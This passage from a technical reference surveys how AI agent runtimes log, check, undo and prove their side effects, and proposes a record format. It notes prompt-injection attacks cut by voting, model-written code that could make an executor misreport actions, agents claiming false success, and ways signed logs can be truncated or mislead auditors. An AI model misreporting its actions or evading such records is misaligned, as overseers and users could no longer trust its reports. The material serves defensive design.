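| 1 | Inference output | Driver | The model's reply |
| 2 | Intent | Driver | The move command |
| 3 | Vote | Voter | Approve |
| 4 | Commit | Decider | Entry 2 may run |
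| 5 | Result | Executor | "1 file(s) moved." |

If the votes go against the action, the Decider writes an abort instead of a commit, and the Driver asks the model what to do next. Administrators can change the voting rules by writing policy entries. Under one policy, the Decider commits every action without waiting for votes.

The log restricts which components can write each type of entry. The Executor runs code that the model wrote, so Balakrishnan and colleagues keep it separate from the Voters and the Decider and don't let it write votes or commits. The voting is mainly for safety. In a test with an older model, it cut the success rate of attacks through planted instructions from 48.2% to 1.4%.

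### A commit entry that comes before the action

Unlike a database's commit record, LogAct's commit entry is written before the Executor acts. Entry 4 permits the Executor to run the move, and only entry 5 records what happened. Someone used to databases might read a log that ends at entry 4 and conclude that the spreadsheet is in the Archive folder, when it could still be on the laptop.

| Last entry about the move | What a reader can conclude | What remains open |
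|---|---|---|
| Intent or vote | The model proposed the move, and the Executor had no permission to run it | Whether permission will follow |
| Abort | The Decider refused the move | Nothing, if the Executor obeys the log |
| Commit | The Executor had permission | Whether the move never started, stopped halfway or finished |
| Result | The Executor reported this output | Whether the output is accurate and the change is durable |

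The last row depends on the Executor. Balakrishnan and colleagues point out that model-written code could alter the Executor so that it misreports its later actions. The log would still show only approved actions but would no longer match the files. A signed receipt from the file server would be stronger evidence.

The log's durability depends on where LogAct stores it. One version keeps it in memory, where a restart erases it. Another uses a local database file, which survives a restart but not the loss of the machine, and a third uses a remote store.

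### Recovery by looking around

After a crash, two Deciders can safely run at once, because both reach the same decision and the Executor ignores a repeated commit. Two Drivers would each propose their own actions, so a new Driver first writes an entry that shuts out the old Driver.

The Executor is harder to restart because its effects are outside the log. Balakrishnan and colleagues aim for at-most-once execution, so a restarted Executor doesn't rerun an action that has a commit but no result. Instead, it writes a special result entry that records the restart. The Driver passes this entry to the model, which proposes new actions, such as listing the Archive folder and then finishing or undoing the move. These go through the Voters like any others. LogAct has only one action in progress at a time, so a crash leaves at most one unknown outcome in the log.

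This recovery relies on a model's read-back, so it can miss a request that is still in flight, as the agents' checks in LIMBO can. An old Executor that has only lost its network connection may also finish the move after the new one has looked. Balakrishnan and colleagues therefore require either that the new Executor cut the old one off from the services it was using or that the actions use services that tolerate repeats. They say they cannot guarantee that recovery leaves everything in a clean state.

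They demonstrated recovery on a job that computed a checksum, a short code derived from a folder's contents, for each of 2,000 folders. The job usually took one or two minutes. On the eighth run, the worker agent wrote slow code and exceeded its three-minute limit. The researchers stopped it and started a recovery agent, which they instructed to read the logged intents, redo the last one without repeating work, and fix any obvious cause of the slowness.

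1. The recovery agent counted the lines in the output file and found 1,184 finished folders.
2. It identified the slow part of the code, which listed and sorted every file before processing any, and tested a replacement on one folder.
3. It processed the remaining 816 folders in 0.36 seconds, about 290 times as fast per folder.

The inspection took 31 seconds, and the agent didn't repeat any finished folder. But this was a single run, which the researchers picked because it was slow. The recovery agent learned from the log which code had been running, and from the output file how far it had got. Few actions leave such a convenient record. The agent's final check reported the number of lines, and the paper doesn't compare the new code's checksums with those the old code would have produced.

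The recovery agent also ran all 816 folders as one action. If it had crashed partway, its log would have ended with a commit and no result, whether it had finished none of the folders or 815.

### The gap between an effect and its record

In *L3M*, Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026) describe an Amazon runtime with a similar log and acknowledge what the log cannot cover. They wrote L3M in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs about its programs. L3M keeps each agent's log in Git, a system for tracking versions of files.

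In L3M, only one process, the sequencer, writes to the log. It works out the agent's next step, such as calling the model or a tool, and logs that step before starting it. If the sequencer dies at any point, its replacement reads the log and treats unfinished work like work a user had interrupted, so L3M needs no separate recovery procedure.

This restores the conversation, but Eisenach and colleagues note that "an effect on the world and the record of its result remain two operations". If L3M logs a $40 charge, sends it, and crashes before logging the reply, the log looks the same as if L3M had crashed before sending the request. L3M therefore depends on the payment service to offer a lookup or accept an idempotency key.

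Before certain edits, L3M saves a file's old contents in an undo journal, so that it can later rewind the agent to an earlier turn and restore the files. A proof shows that a restored file has exactly the bytes the edit replaced, assuming Git returns what it stored. PostgreSQL's developers made a comparable assumption about `fsync` that turned out to be false. Rewinding can't undo a web request or changes the agent has already sent to another machine.

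L3M uses this distinction to decide which actions need review. An agent can freely take actions that the runtime can undo or whose reach it has limited in advance. For other actions, a second model discusses the action with the agent, and if the two can't find a safer way to do the same work, a person decides.

### Holding effects back until a check passes

Another approach delays an effect until the whole task has passed a check. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent investigating a service outage. The agent reads logs that happen to contain a password-like key, summarises them and posts the summary to a Slack channel. Each step looks reasonable, but together they could leak the key.

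Cordon treats the task as one transaction. Commands run in a temporary copy of the workspace. Later steps use the changed copy, and the real files stay unchanged. Messages and other outgoing actions wait in an "effect outbox". Each entry records the destination, the content, the earlier results it came from, its approval, an idempotency key and its release status. When the task is ready to commit, Cordon checks all the changes and messages together. It then writes a manifest that lists them, copies the file changes into the real workspace and releases the messages.

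Under this arrangement, the original files in Gupta's Gemini CLI session would probably have stayed in place, because the `move` command would have run on a copy and Cordon lets commands write only inside that copy. However, Cordon's prototype runs on macOS and Linux, and Gupta used Windows.

After a crash, Cordon decides what to do from the last state it recorded:

| Recorded state | What Cordon does |
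|---|---|
| Prepared, with no record that anything ran | Aborts the transaction |
| Running, with records of only some steps | Leaves the transaction for a person to review |
| Checking | Repeats the check |
| Check passed and manifest written | Finishes copying if the files still match the manifest, and otherwise rolls back |
| Message still waiting in the outbox | Keeps it waiting |
| Message sent, outcome unclear | Holds it for audit or compensation, unless there is evidence that the first attempt did not complete |

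In the last case, a transactional outbox relay would resend the message. Cordon doesn't, because some services may not discard repeats, so some messages may never go out.

Cordon needs a description of each tool's reads, writes and outside effects. It rejects tools without one or records them as outside its protection. Holding a message back requires nothing from the receiving service, but resending it safely requires that service's support.

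Chen and colleagues built 45 workflows that each contained a risky effect, such as deleting many files or sending out text derived from a secret. An unprotected agent carried out the effect in all 45. Imitations of existing defences stopped 14, and Cordon stopped all 45. The researchers designed both the workflows and the rules defining a violation, so the result shows that Cordon's checks work as intended but is weak evidence of how many problems they would catch elsewhere. When a person approved every risky action, tasks took 23% longer on average, including the wait for approval.

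In another test, Cordon undid an agent's bad step in a median of 4 milliseconds. It left no stray changes, and the agent could continue in all 15 trials. Git's ordinary restore command left a median of 73 differences. A more thorough Git cleanup removed them in most tasks but failed when the agent had changed file permissions. These trials didn't interrupt Cordon itself, so they don't test the crash rules in the table.

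### Treating each action by whether it can be undone

Holding back every outgoing action would stall a task like the flight booking, because the agent needs the price and reference before it can continue. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by holding back only some effects. Each tool has an adapter of about 17 lines of code that specifies which resource a call touches, supplies an idempotency key, and assigns the effect to a class.

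| Class | Example | When the tool runs | What the agent receives | If the task fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Booking a hotel room | Immediately | The hotel's confirmation | Atomix cancels the booking |
| Bufferable | Writing a local file | At commit | Notice that the change is staged | Atomix discards the change |
| Irreversible | Sending an email | At commit | Notice that the call is queued | Atomix discards the email |

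Atomix commits a transaction only after the runtime has declared that it will add no more actions and all earlier transactions on the same resources have finished. If something the agent read has changed in the meantime, Atomix aborts the transaction and retries it. For example, if one agent cancels an order while another is changing its delivery address, the second agent would have to start again from the cancelled order.

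When a transaction aborts, Atomix labels each effect "clean" if its compensation worked, "leaked" if it was irreversible and had already gone out, or "unresolved" if its compensation failed or was missing. If a transaction holds two emails and the second fails after the first has been sent, Atomix records a partial commit that names both. No runtime can prevent such a partial commit unless the email services support something like two-phase commit.

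Mohammadi and colleagues compared Atomix with simplified versions of other methods. In one test, GPT-4.1 handled retail customer service tasks, and each tool call had a 10% chance of taking effect but still returning an error, like the lost reply to the $40 charge. A task counted as clean if it succeeded without duplicates or leftover changes. In another test, a workflow had to abort, and the researchers counted how often an email went out anyway.

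| Method | Clean tasks with lost replies (of 30) | Emails sent despite the abort (of 500) |
|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 63% | 0 |
| Restoring a checkpoint and replaying | 57% | 200 |
| Saga with compensation | 43% | 400 |
| No transactions | 30% | 500 |

The first column is weak evidence because, with 30 tasks per method, the 95% intervals for Atomix (44% to 80%) and the saga (25% to 63%) overlap. The email result is clearer, but the saga is at a disadvantage because it sends the email immediately. It would probably have sent fewer if it had waited until after its pivot. Two other methods that hold emails until a confirmation step also sent none.

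Atomix depends heavily on correct adapters. When the researchers deliberately put email in the wrong class, 300 of the 500 emails went out. The keys may be another weakness. Most of the example keys contain a number that changes when Atomix retries a transaction, so the retry would have a different key from the original request. Atomix would then depend on the compensation having worked, and a late commit could still cause a duplicate.

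The lost replies in these tests were errors that the runtime received while it was running. Atomix's protection against duplicates after the runtime itself crashes has been tested only with unit tests on a single machine.

### Compensating, retrying and rewinding

*SagaLLM* (2025), by Chang and Geng, applies sagas to groups of agents. It pairs each operation with a compensating one, as Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed. It also selects which information to carry from one operation to the next, because a long conversation can exceed what the model can take in. If the agents were booking a trip, this information would have to include the booking references. The scheme works only with services that allow cancellation.

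Sun, Wang and Li (2026), in *Agentic Transaction*, define a transaction by whether its result is convincing. Their data-analysis agent explores the data, runs code and checks the result, and treats each cycle as a transaction. If the check fails, the agent retries and keeps the failed attempt out of its memory and files. The append-only workspace records tool calls, model calls and file versions.

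Part of the check measures how much the evidence raises the probability a small model assigns to a decision. If the evidence makes little difference, the agent tries again. On KramaBench, a set of 104 data-analysis tasks, this agent scored 74.6%, compared with 64.0% for Claude Code with the same underlying model. With a stronger model, the scores were 77.4% and 74.2%. In one of the benchmark's six domains, letting failed attempts into the memory and workspace lowered the score from 90.0% to 78.3%.

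These results concern the quality of analysis. Sun and colleagues also propose reusable agent skills with idempotency keys, action logs and automatic compensation, but their experiments don't test how these skills would handle a payment or an email.

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) restores earlier states instead of compensating. It saves a checkpoint of the conversation and the workspace files each time the model makes a decision. When the agent gets stuck, it picks an earlier checkpoint and writes a note about what went wrong. The runtime then restores the files and the conversation and adds the note.

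Restoring can succeed where compensation doesn't. In one task, an agent had to catalogue image files, including six deliberately damaged ones that had to stay unchanged. Without AgentRewind, the agent ran a program with the wrong setting and overwrote the six files. It then created new damaged files, but their contents didn't match the originals, so it failed the task. With AgentRewind, the agent made the same mistake, went back to the point before it, and completed the task.

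Zhuang and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on 82 engineering tasks in which a program reported the first unmet requirement after each attempt. They also removed parts of AgentRewind:

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No rewinding | 62.2% |
| AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| Files not restored | 43.9% |
| Conversation not restored | 65.9% |
| No note about the failed attempt | 51.2% |

Restoring the conversation without the files was worse than not rewinding, probably because the workspace still contained changes that the conversation no longer mentioned.

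The same mismatch could arise with effects outside the workspace, because AgentRewind cannot undo network requests or calls to other services. If an agent emails a customer and then rewinds to a point before the email, the restored conversation has no record of it, and the agent may send another unless it mentioned the first in its note. A runtime could avoid this by keeping a separate list of external effects and adding it to every restored conversation.

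### Where the database analogy breaks down

These systems use "commit" to mean different things, so a reader has to know which system wrote a log before drawing conclusions from it.

| System | What "commit" means |
|---|---|
| Database | The changes have happened and will survive a crash |
| LogAct | The Executor may run the action |
| Cordon | The task passed its checks, so its file changes become real and its messages may go out |
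| Atomix | Completed effects are final, and held effects run now |
| Agentic Transaction | A result passed its checks, so later steps may use it |

Balakrishnan and colleagues argue that agents can't simply adopt write-ahead logging, because it assumes structured transactions that the database knows how to undo and redo. An agent may run any code the model writes, and that code has no predefined undo step. They make the same objection to durable execution, which requires the programmer to supply compensations in advance.

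This is right about services but too strong about files. A runtime can restore a file without understanding the command that changed it, either by saving the old contents first, as L3M's journal and AgentRewind's checkpoints do, or by running the command on a copy, as Cordon does.

A hotel booking has no old contents to save, so somebody has to declare how to cancel it. Atomix shows that this is practical for a fixed set of tools. But Atomix controls only calls that go through its adapters, and an agent with a general command line can contact the hotel's website from a script. LogAct's method works for any action, including one that nobody anticipated, but the result depends on the model's judgement. A runtime could use declared undo steps where they exist and inspection elsewhere, provided its log recorded which method settled each unknown outcome.

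Recovery in ARIES also relies on the log entry number stored on each page, and most of what an agent changes has no equivalent. An idempotency key or order number stored with a $40 charge is similar, because the runtime can use it to look up that exact request. An ordinary file has no such number, and other people can change it too. If the runtime finds budget.xlsx in the Archive folder during recovery, the file alone doesn't show whether the agent or a colleague moved it there. If the runtime restores an old version, it may overwrite changes that someone else made after the crash.

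## What an agent's action record should contain, and who can confirm it

After a crash, a runtime relies on what it recorded about each action, and much of that information comes from the interface it uses to call tools. For many agents, this interface is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in which a server offers tools, such as "create invoice", and a client inside the runtime calls them.

### What current interfaces record

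Neither MCP nor OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what programs do, reserves a field for evidence that an effect exists.

| Element | What it contains | What it is evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| MCP request | Tool name, arguments and a request ID | Issue, if the runtime stores it before sending |
| MCP result | The tool's output and an error flag, `isError` | Acknowledgement |
| MCP annotations | Hints about the tool, such as whether it is destructive | Nothing about any particular call |
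| MCP task | An ID and a status for a long-running call | Acknowledgement that the server took on the work, and later that the work ended |
| OpenTelemetry tool span | Start and end times, tool name, call ID and any error type | Issue and reply, from the runtime's side |

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), from the July revision of the specification, describes two ways to report a failure. If the request is faulty, for example because it names an unknown tool, the server returns a protocol error. If the tool runs into a problem, such as an invalid date or a failed API call, the server returns a result with `isError: true`.

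`isError: false` means only that the tool reported no error, and `isError: true` doesn't prove that nothing happened. If an MCP server asks a payment company to charge $40 and gets no answer, it will probably report a failed API call, although the charge may have gone through. The flag has no value for an unknown outcome.

Under the specification, clients should pass tool errors to the model but can choose whether to pass on protocol errors, which include server errors. The model may therefore continue without being told about a failure that reached the runtime. A tool can guard against another cause of false success by declaring the structure of its output. If a refund tool's declared output must include a refund number, a client that checks results against the declaration will catch an "ok" with an empty record.

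A request ID can't serve as an idempotency key because it changes when a client resends a call after losing the connection. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the July revision removed the ability to resume a broken response stream. The client must instead send the call again as a new request with a new ID, and the protocol doesn't identify it to the server as a repeat. A reference architecture published by the Agentic AI Foundation warns that the new request model doesn't "make side effects safe to retry". A tool's developer can still add a key as an ordinary argument, a practice Li wants to standardise.

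The client can also produce errors, for example when it stops waiting. Under the Model Context Protocol (2026) specification, developers should make these errors clearly distinguishable from the server's. An action record needs the same distinction, because a refusal from the payment service may establish the outcome, but a local timeout never does.

For slow work, a server can return a task ID at once and let the client ask for the status later. Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* defines the statuses, and two of them are easy to misread:

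- "Completed" includes calls that returned `isError: true`, so a refused refund can be a completed task.
- "Failed" is for protocol-level errors, but a server may also mark a task as failed once its storage period has run out.

Cancelling a task is only a request, so the task may still complete. The server must store a task durably before it returns its ID, and clients should store the ID so that they can resume after a crash. But if the reply containing the ID gets lost, the client can't look up the task by ID, and it can't list the server's tasks because the July revision removed that request.

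OpenTelemetry represents a tool call as a span, which is a timed entry. Under its 2025 conventions for generative AI, which were still in development, a span held the tool's name, the call's ID and, if the call ended in an error, an error type. The arguments and the result were optional. Programs normally export a span when it ends, so a crash during a call can leave no trace of it. An intent record covers that case. MCP now recommends OpenTelemetry in place of its own logging feature and describes how to send trace identifiers with a request. This lets a reader match the client's span with the server's, which at least shows whether the request arrived.

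### Receipts signed by the runtime

The model, the runtime and the service that received the request can each provide evidence of an action. The model's own report is the weakest evidence, as the previous studies of false success showed, but it requires no new software, and only the model can explain why it chose the action.

The runtime can do better because it makes the calls. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes NabaOS, a runtime that creates a receipt after every tool call and signs it with a secret key that the model never receives. The model gets the tool's output and the receipt's ID. It tags each claim in its answer with the kind of evidence behind it and the receipt it relies on, and a program compares the claims with the receipts.

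| Field in the receipt | Content | Covered by the signature, as printed |
|---|---|---|
| ID | A unique identifier | Yes |
| Tool name | For example, "email_search" | Yes |
| Input hash | A short code computed from the arguments | Yes |
| Output hash | A short code computed from the raw output | Yes |
| Result count | For example, 3 | No |
| Facts | Extracted details, such as a sender and subject | No |
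| Timestamp | The time of the call | Yes |
| Duration | For example, 150 milliseconds | No |

Basu writes that changing the result count would invalidate the signature, but the printed formula covers only five of the eight fields. Someone who kept the raw output could still detect the change through the output hash.

Basu tested NabaOS by planting errors in 1,200 otherwise correct answers and leaving 600 unchanged. It wrongly flagged 4% of the unchanged answers and added about 12 milliseconds per response.

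| Planted error | Detected |
|---|---|
| A reference to a tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
| "Nothing found" when the tool had returned results | 91.3% |
| A wrong fact, such as the wrong sender | 89.1% |
| A wrong number of results | 87.6% |
| An inference presented as a fact | 82.3% |
| A source that the agent never fetched | 78.4% |

Basu gives the overall detection rate as 91%, but the rates for the six kinds of error, which were equally common, average 87%. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The test used planted errors, which may be easier to find than the ones models make. None of the test answers claimed that a failed action had succeeded, and the receipt has no field for whether the call succeeded. If a refund tool returned "refund period expired", the receipt would prove that the call took place. Whether the program detected a false claim about the refund would depend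 on the facts it had extracted.

A single developer can adopt these receipts without help from any service. They protect the user from the model's mistakes, but anyone with the secret key, including the company that runs the agent, can make a valid receipt.

*CATP* (Zhou, 2026) describes receipts intended for an outside auditor. CATP checks each action against a policy before Claude Code or Codex runs it, and blocks the action if it cannot first store its decision on disk. It later issues a receipt covering the stored decision to allow or deny. CATP signs the receipt with a private key, and the auditor needs only the matching public key, which can verify signatures but not create them. Like the commit entry in LogAct, the decision precedes the action, so it doesn't show that the action ran.

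Zhou's own tests show that a valid signature can accompany a misleading record. Zhou signed receipts that contradicted the log entries they referred to, for example about whether CATP had allowed the action. The original verifier accepted five kinds of contradiction because it checked the signature but did not compare those fields. A corrected version rejected all five.

Another problem arises before signing. CATP's component for Codex joins a command's arguments with spaces, so a command that prints "a b" and one that prints "ab" produced the same record. Zhou tested this with artificial input and didn't show that an attacker could exploit it. But the gap is the same kind as in the D: drive deletion, where a command's text and its effect differed because of how the shell read it.

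Whoever controls the machine can also delete the latest entries. Zhou cut a log of 600 entries to 550, and the remaining log still passed verification. An outsider with a checkpoint from entry 400 could detect a cut to 350 but not the cut to 550. An auditor therefore has to trust the host, obtain its public key separately and keep checkpoints elsewhere. Even then, Zhou doesn't claim that a receipt proves execution. In one test, Codex edited a file with CATP's permission and sent no event afterwards, so the only record of the edit was the decision to allow it.

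### Receipts signed by the receiving service

Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes that the service sign instead, because it took part in the action and neither the agent nor its operator controls its key. In Figuera's protocol, Sello, this works as follows:

1. The agent presents an authorisation token that contains its owner's public encryption key. The token's issuer has signed it, so the agent can't substitute another key.
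2. The service carries out the request or refuses it.
3. The service writes a receipt with the type of action, hashes of the input and output, the time, and a status of "success", "error" or "denied".
4. It encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, signs it and sends it to a public log that accepts additions but no changes.
5. The owner searches the log for receipts that belong to the token, verifies them and decrypts them.

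A compromised agent can't forge a receipt in this scheme, but the owner can't conclude much from a missing one. The agent may never have called the service, the service may not take part, or the log's response may have omitted the receipt. Figuera also lets services submit receipts in the background, so a receipt can arrive well after the effect.

A crash between steps 2 and 4 creates the dual-write problem again, leaving a charge on the card and no receipt. The service could avoid this with a transactional outbox, storing the receipt in the same transaction as the charge, but the protocol doesn't require that.

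A receipt can also be false if the service cooperates with a dishonest operator or has a bug that makes it sign "success" wrongly. An MCP server that forwards requests to a payment company can sign only for the reply it received, not for the charge. For files on a laptop, there is usually no separate service to sign a receipt.

Adoption is the larger obstacle. Services would have to produce receipts, token issuers would have to include the owners' keys, and someone would have to maintain a trusted list of the services' keys. Figuera puts current adoption at zero and says services have no reason to start. They might have one if regulators required receipts, payment systems withheld settlement without them, or customers paid more for services that issue them. Creating a receipt takes only about 0.45 milliseconds of computing time, excluding communication with a public log.

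Like a signed receipt, an ordinary read-back uses evidence from the service. If the runtime looks up a charge and stores the answer, an owner who trusts the runtime gains little from having the service sign it. Signed receipts matter most when the reader doesn't trust the company that keeps the record.

### A record format

The format below is this reference's own combination of the devices described so far. It is not a published standard, and nobody has tested it. Each intended effect is one operation, and the runtime adds an entry whenever the operation changes state.

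| State | Evidence needed to enter it |
|---|---|
| Proposed | The runtime has extracted a tool call from the model's output and stored it |
| Issued | The runtime has stored this entry durably and is about to send the request |
| Acknowledged | The target has replied to this request and reported success |
| Confirmed | A read-back has found the effect and matched it to this operation, or the system that holds the effect has signed a receipt for it |
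| Failed | The effect does not exist and cannot appear later, for example because the target refused the request before acting |
| Unknown | The request went out, or may have gone out, and the evidence doesn't settle what happened |
| Compensated | Another operation has counteracted this one, and that operation is itself confirmed |

The runtime writes "issued" before it sends a request, so "issued" means the request may have gone out. After a restart, every operation whose last state is "issued" becomes "unknown". No state is called "committed", because the word means different things in databases, LogAct and Cordon.

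The status "failed" needs the strongest evidence, because people and programs take it to mean they can retry the action. A lookup that finds no effect is enough only if the request can no longer run.

Some actions never get beyond "acknowledged". If an email service accepts a message but offers no way to check its delivery, the summary should report that the service accepted the email.

| Field | Content | Purpose |
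|---|---|---|
| Operation identifier | One ID for each intended effect, chosen by the runtime | Ties together the entries for retries, checks and compensation |
| Key | The idempotency key, or another reference that the service stores with the effect | Makes a retry safe, or lets a lookup find this exact request |
| Target | The full path, account or address | Shows where the effect should be |
| Time | When the runtime wrote the entry, and the service's own time if it gives one | Shows how long a request has been outstanding |
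| Reply | The exact status and text, and whether they came from the target or the runtime | Separates a refusal from a local timeout |
| Check | The query, its result and its time | Shows what evidence supports the state, and how old it is |
| Compensation | The ID of the operation that counteracts this one | Explains a charge and a refund on the same statement |

The target has to be a full path because the meaning of a relative one, such as the two dots in Gupta's `mkdir` command, depends on the directory where the runtime started the command. NabaOS and Sello store hashes of the arguments, which protects private data, but a reader can't tell from a hash alone which file moved. The target therefore has to be readable, and the operator has to restrict who can see the log.

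If one command has several effects, such as moving twenty files, the runtime should create an operation for each. If it cannot list the effects in advance, it should create a single operation for the whole command, which can be "confirmed" only after a check has covered every effect.

An action the agent never issued has no entry in the record. If every claim in the agent's report has to cite an operation identifier, a program can detect claims without one.

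### A folder and three files

Suppose a user asks an agent to create the folder `D:\Invoices\2026` and move three files into it from `D:\Inbox`. The model proposes all four actions together. The runtime holds the moves until it confirms that the folder exists, but Windows returns an error and does not create it.

| Operation | Target | Last state | Issued | Reply | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
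| F1, create folder | `D:\Invoices\2026` | Failed | 10:00:01 | From the shell: exit status 1, "Access is denied." | 10:00:02, no such folder |
| F2, move jan.pdf | `D:\Invoices\2026\jan.pdf` | Proposed | Never | None | 10:00:02, file still in `D:\Inbox` |
| F3, move feb.pdf | `D:\Invoices\2026\feb.pdf` | Proposed | Never | None | 10:00:02, file still in `D:\Inbox` |
| F4, move mar.pdf | `D:\Invoices\2026\mar.pdf` | Proposed | Never | None | 10:00:02, file still in `D:\Inbox` |

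The key field is empty because these shell commands don't accept keys, and there is nothing to compensate. The person would read this:

> No files were moved because Windows refused to create the folder D:\Invoices\2026 (access denied). At 10:00 all three files were still in D:\Inbox.

An ordinary program can produce this text from the entries. If the model wrote it instead, it could report a success that the record doesn't contain.

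In Gupta's session, the move ran after a `mkdir` that nobody had confirmed. With this format, the checks would have found no files in the old folder and no destination folder. Each move would have been recorded as "unknown", regardless of the shell's output. The summary could then have said that the files were in neither place and that nobody had searched elsewhere.

### A payment that appears later

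Suppose an agent charges a customer $40 for order 318. The payment service doesn't accept idempotency keys, but it stores a reference with each charge, so the runtime puts "318-1" in the key field and sends it with the charge.

| Time | Operation | State | Reply or check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00:00 | P1, charge $40 | Proposed | None |
| 14:00:01 | P1 | Issued | None |
| 14:00:31 | P1 | Unknown | From the runtime: no reply after 30 seconds |
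| 14:00:32 | P1 | Unknown | Search for 318-1: no charge |
| 14:10:00 | P1 | Confirmed | Search for 318-1: charge C-77, $40, made at 14:00:46 |
| 15:20:00 | P2, refund C-77 | Proposed | None |
| 15:20:01 | P2 | Issued | None |
| 15:20:02 | P2 | Acknowledged | From the service: refund R-12, $40 |
| 15:20:05 | P2 | Confirmed | Lookup of C-77: $40 refunded |
| 15:20:05 | P1 | Compensated | Compensation: P2 |

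The search at 14:00:32 doesn't change the state because the request may still be running. At that point the person would read:

> The outcome is unknown. The payment service has not replied to a request to charge $40 for order 318. No charge had appeared by 14:00:32, but it could still go through. Please do not charge the customer again. The next check is at 14:10.

Ten minutes later the summary changes:

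> Done. The service charged $40 for order 318 at 14:00:46 (charge C-77).

The customer cancels the order in the afternoon, which produces the last five entries. The entries for P1 stay in the log, so anyone who later finds both a charge and a refund on the statement can trace them to the same order.

With a service that honours idempotency keys, the runtime could have resent the request with the same key at 14:00:32 instead of waiting.

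### Which actions to check first

Recording and checking an action both take time. Zhou measured a median of about 85 milliseconds for CATP to evaluate an action and store the decision, which is barely noticeable when the model takes several seconds to choose each step. But CATP handled only about four calls per second, including the time to start its own program, so 10,000 separate file moves would take roughly 40 minutes. Reading back the result to check it adds another request, which is slower and more expensive if the model has to choose the query and interpret the answer. The runtime can do the read-back itself for familiar tools if someone has written a check for each.

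If a runtime can't check everything, a sensible order would be:

1. Actions that a deletion, an overwrite or another irreversible step depends on. A copy needs checking before the agent deletes the original, and a folder before it moves files there.
2. Operations with an unknown outcome, before anyone repeats them.
3. Payments, bookings and messages, where a duplicate or a false success affects other people and may go unnoticed for days.
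4. Actions whose reply contains nothing specific, such as an empty result or a bare "ok".

Confirming most other actions can wait until the end of the task, when one check may cover many of them. For example, listing the destination folder once can show whether twenty files arrived.

MCP's annotations can help with this sorting. A Model Context Protocol (2026) blog post describes four hints, which indicate whether a tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it reaches outside systems. A read-only tool has no effect to confirm, and a tool that is safe to repeat may not need a check before a retry. If a server gives no hints, clients should assume that the tool can make destructive changes, is unsafe to repeat, and reaches outside systems.

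Many servers omit the hints, and a server can give false ones, so a tool marked read-only may still delete files. Under the specification, clients should therefore not trust annotations unless they trust the server. The operator can keep a separate list of the tools an agent uses most, noting which ones change things and how to check each, much as Atomix does with its adapters.
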